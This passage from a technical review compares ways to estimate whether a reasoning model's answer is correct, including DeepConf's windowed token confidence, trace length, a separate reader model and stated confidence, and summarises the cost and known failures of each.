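The windows are meant to catch a low-confidence stretch that an average over the whole trace would hide. If a trace of 20,480 tokens has a confidence of 15 throughout, except for one stretch of 2,048 tokens at 10, the average is still 14.5, but the lowest window average is 10.

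Fu, Wang and colleagues sampled many traces per problem, kept those with the highest confidence scores and took a vote weighted by confidence. The table shows accuracy in percent with 512 traces per problem. The last two columns use only the top tenth of traces. HMMT is a mathematics competition, and DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3-8B model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and questions | One trace | Majority vote | Bottom-10% score | Tail score |
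|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 90.5 | 88.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 68.9 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

On HMMT 2025, keeping the traces with the best tail scores raises one model's accuracy by 14 points and lowers another's by 4. The set has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The researchers repeated each experiment 64 times with different traces, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't add problems. The 4-point loss could be an accident of one problem, but the 14-point gain is too large for that to be likely.

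Nearly all the benefit came from discarding traces. Keeping all 512 traces and weighting each vote by average confidence never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points. Discarding is also riskier, because a vote among the most confident tenth of traces can go wrong when a model is confident in a mistake. Fu, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the top 90% as a more balanced option, but this usually made little difference in their results.

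The lowest-group score can also save computation. DeepConf generates 16 complete traces, sets a threshold from their scores, and stops any later trace whose window average falls below it. This cut generated tokens by up to 84.7% compared with running all 512 traces to the end.

### Which tokens carry the signal

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) computed each response's negative entropy over different sets of tokens and correlated it with accuracy on three datasets. The correlation was much higher for the last stretch of the response than for the first. But it was low for the tokens of the final answer, even when earlier copies of the answer were included.

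The paper's introduction contradicts its detailed analysis by listing confidence in the final answer's tokens among the strongest correlates of accuracy. The detailed analysis is better evidence because it compares the token sets directly. But the models were instruction-tuned and wrote at most 3,072 tokens per response, so the result may not fully apply to models trained to write long traces.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also used confidence as a reward, training models to lower the average entropy of their responses without checking any answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 57.7% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 52.8% when the rewards were random, so confidence across a whole response must have carried some information about quality. It isn't a dependable score after such training, however, because the reward encourages a model to be certain whether it is right or wrong.

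Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, examined position in the trace more finely, using a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained a small neural network to predict correctness from DeepConf's token scores alone. On GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, a network given the scores of 64 tokens at a time generally separated right from wrong answers better when the tokens came from nearer the end of the trace. A network given the last 2,048 scores did better than the plain average of those scores.

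Learning a confidence score this way requires many labelled traces: the training set for each benchmark had 76,800, with 128 for each of 600 questions. The description of the AUROC suggests that it compares traces across questions. If so, part of the network's success may come from detecting hard questions.

These findings are compatible with answer-token probabilities being uninformative about accuracy, because the last 2,048 tokens usually include the final checks and any hesitation over them, while the few answer tokens contain only the conclusion.

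### Confidence scores that mostly measure length

A longer trace has more windows, so its lowest window average tends to be lower even if the model is no less certain, just as the lowest of ten dice rolls tends to be lower than the lowest of two. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested how much of DeepConf's lowest-group score comes from this effect.

Mallappa sampled 16 traces for each of 200 problems from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Liu, Liu and Ran. The AUROC compares right and wrong traces only when they come from the same problem. For the last row, Mallappa first removed the part of each score that trace length could predict.

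| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter traces ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest group confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone predicts correctness better than the confidence score on MATH-500 and about as well on GSM8K. Without the part that length explains, the confidence score is no better than chance on either benchmark. Length also matches or beats every other confidence score in the study, including the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

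To check the explanation, Mallappa scored individual long traces from MATH-500 on their first 2,048 tokens and then on their first 6,144. The lowest window average was 0.74 lower with the longer portion, but only 0.15 lower when Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same traces. A model's confidence drifts slowly as it writes, so a whole window can fall in a stretch of low confidence. Shuffling spreads the low values out, which gives all windows similar averages.

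Removing the effect of length may also remove some real information about uncertainty. A model that is stuck may write more and assign lower probabilities to its tokens, in which case length and token confidence both reflect the same difficulty. The last row of the table therefore shows only whether the confidence score adds anything to a token count. It didn't on these data, and a token count is much easier to obtain.

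Filtering by confidence also did not consistently improve the vote, but it had almost no room to do so on MATH-500, where a majority vote was right on 92.0% of problems and only 92.5% had even one correct trace. Mallappa also simulated early stopping and found that sampling fewer traces worked better on MATH-500. At half the full compute, its accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule. On GSM8K, the methods were about equal.

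Mallappa acknowledges that the audit doesn't explain DeepConf's gains on harder problems. It used one small model, and 44% of the answered MATH-500 traces and 75% of the GSM8K traces were shorter than a single window, so their lowest-group score was the same as their average confidence. DeepConf's gains could still come partly from preferring short traces. Repeating its HMMT experiments with length as a competing score would show whether token confidence adds anything beyond length in the larger models.

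### Trace length as a confidence score

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested trace length alone as a confidence score. They compared six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 with non-reasoning versions, using ten datasets and three prompts that asked for a confidence as well as an answer. Length was a weak predictor of accuracy before reasoning training. Afterwards, a shorter trace was a useful sign of a correct answer, and length's average AUROC was within two or three points of stated confidence's.

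The two scores also contain partly different information. Devic and colleagues rescaled both to have the same mean and spread, then added them, counting shorter traces as more confident. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the sum was the best of the three scores in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Computing the sum requires no labelled answers, but rescaling requires a batch of responses.

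Devic and colleagues report that length remained informative after they controlled for difficulty, which suggests that the effect doesn't arise only because harder questions need more steps and produce more mistakes. Mallappa's AUROC of 0.715 on MATH-500 supports this, because it compares attempts at the same problem. The effect doesn't require reinforcement learning either, since two of the models learned to reason only by supervised training on examples. Any tendency of GRPO to lengthen wrong responses therefore can't be the whole explanation.

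Devic and colleagues attribute much of the signal to *forking tokens*, where the model's next-token distribution is typically spread over several candidates. These include words such as "maybe" and "wait", and longer traces contain more of them. Counting only how often the single most uncertain token appeared gave a good confidence score. Mallappa found that token confidence drops sharply at words like "wait" and recovers over about 50 tokens. On MATH-500, wrong traces had 6.7 such words per thousand tokens and right ones had 5.8. With a difference that small, a single "wait" is almost no evidence that a trace is wrong, but the difference may add up over several thousand tokens.

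A length threshold chosen on one kind of question is unlikely to work on another, because a correct proof can need many more tokens than a correct date. Length is also uninformative when the user fixes it, as Jurayj and colleagues did.

### What a separate reader learns from the trace

A reasoning trace may contain signs of doubt in its wording as well as its length. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave a second model only a DeepSeek model's reasoning trace and had it estimate the probability that the answer was correct. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the DeepSeek model's own stated confidence.

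Most of the information in the stated confidence therefore seems to be available from the text. If a trace considers three people who might have won a prize and picks one without giving a reason, a reader has grounds to doubt the answer, even if the answer token's probability is near one. The result also fits Xi and colleagues' finding that a classifier could predict correctness on trivia questions without the model's activations.

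However, a trace usually restates the question, so the second model could have judged some answers from its own knowledge. Testing it only on questions it can't answer would show how much it learns from the reasoning. Two scores with similar AUROCs can also disagree about many individual answers. The experiment therefore shows that a model with no access to the DeepSeek model's activations can do almost as well, but not that the DeepSeek model arrives at its confidence by rereading its trace.

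### Two studies of stated confidence

Studies seem to disagree on whether reasoning makes stated confidence better calibrated. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply.

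Yoon and colleagues compared models trained to reason with models that weren't, while Mei and colleagues' finding concerns how much a reasoning model reasons. Both findings can be true of the same model, because its calibration can improve with reasoning training and then worsen when it reasons for longer. Suppose a non-reasoning model states 95% confidence on average and is right 60% of the time, a gap of 35 points. After reasoning training, it states 90% and is right 75% of the time, which reduces the gap to 15 points. If it then reasons for longer, states 96% and is right 77% of the time, the gap grows to 19 points.

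The models also expressed confidence in different ways. Devic and colleagues reused prompts from both studies. The one from Yoon and colleagues asks for a phrase such as "Highly Likely", while one from Mei and colleagues asks for a number from 0 to 100. Measuring calibration requires turning phrases into numbers, and reading "very likely" as 0.99 instead of 0.90 can change the ECE by up to nine points. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the phrases.

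By that measure, Devic and colleagues found that stated confidence generally improved after reasoning training, whether the models expressed it in phrases or numbers. This supports Yoon and colleagues' view that training helps, but it doesn't show what happens when the same model reasons for longer. Reasoning also doesn't help on every task. When Kumaran switched it on in Qwen3-235B, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.65 to 0.70 on MMLU-Pro but fell from 0.56 to 0.54 on SimpleQA, which mostly tests recall. Finlay and colleagues found that further training with a plain right/wrong reward can also make stated confidence less informative.

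### Confidence as willingness to commit

Even when stated confidence is informative, it may measure something other than the chance of being right. In Kumaran's study, a model answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a third request, it chose whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. The first two requests didn't mention this choice.

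Stated confidence predicted whether the model would answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16. The models still abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in all 16 combinations.

Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its estimate falls below 0.6, the estimate will predict abstention perfectly but correctness imperfectly. Kumaran therefore took models that answered without reasoning and removed from their stated confidence the part that the option probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness at about chance (0.49). This is good evidence that stated confidence in these models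 partly reflects a willingness to stand by an answer, separate from the evidence for that answer.

The case is weaker for reasoning models. Their option probabilities were only weakly related to correctness, so controlling for them leaves most of any real estimate of accuracy in place. The models also rated their confidence and chose whether to abstain with the same trace in context, and a confidently worded trace could have influenced both. Anyone who uses stated confidence to decide which answers to trust should still check it against labelled answers, because a model's readiness to commit to an answer can make the score look more reliable than it is.

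### Cost, access and known failures

The table compares these readings with the answer token's probability and with agreement across samples.

| Reading | Extra cost | Access needed | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Almost none | Token probabilities at the answer | Often near one for right and wrong answers alike |
| Answer forced at 95% | One short answer, plus labelled questions to fit the temperature | The trace and option probabilities | Can come after the model has settled, or before it has narrowed down the options |
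| Token confidence in windows | Little for one trace, but up to 512 traces per problem for DeepConf's vote | Several token probabilities at every step | May mostly measure length; can favour confident mistakes |
| Trace length | None | A token count | Uninformative without reasoning training or at a fixed length; thresholds depend on the task |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens or a short request | The model's text output | Often too high; can follow willingness to commit |
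| Separate reader | A second model has to read the trace | The full text of the trace | May judge the question instead of the reasoning |
| Agreement across samples | A full response for every sample | The final answers | Misses mistakes that the model repeats |

Access to token probabilities depends on both the service and the model. Kumaran obtained option probabilities for Qwen3-235B through Google's Vertex AI cloud service and for Gemini 3 Flash through an internal Google interface, so outside customers may not be able to get the Gemini probabilities. Option probabilities weren't available in that study for Kimi K2 Think or gpt-oss-120b, but gpt-oss-120b has open weights, and Fu, Wang and colleagues used its token probabilities to compute DeepConf's scores.
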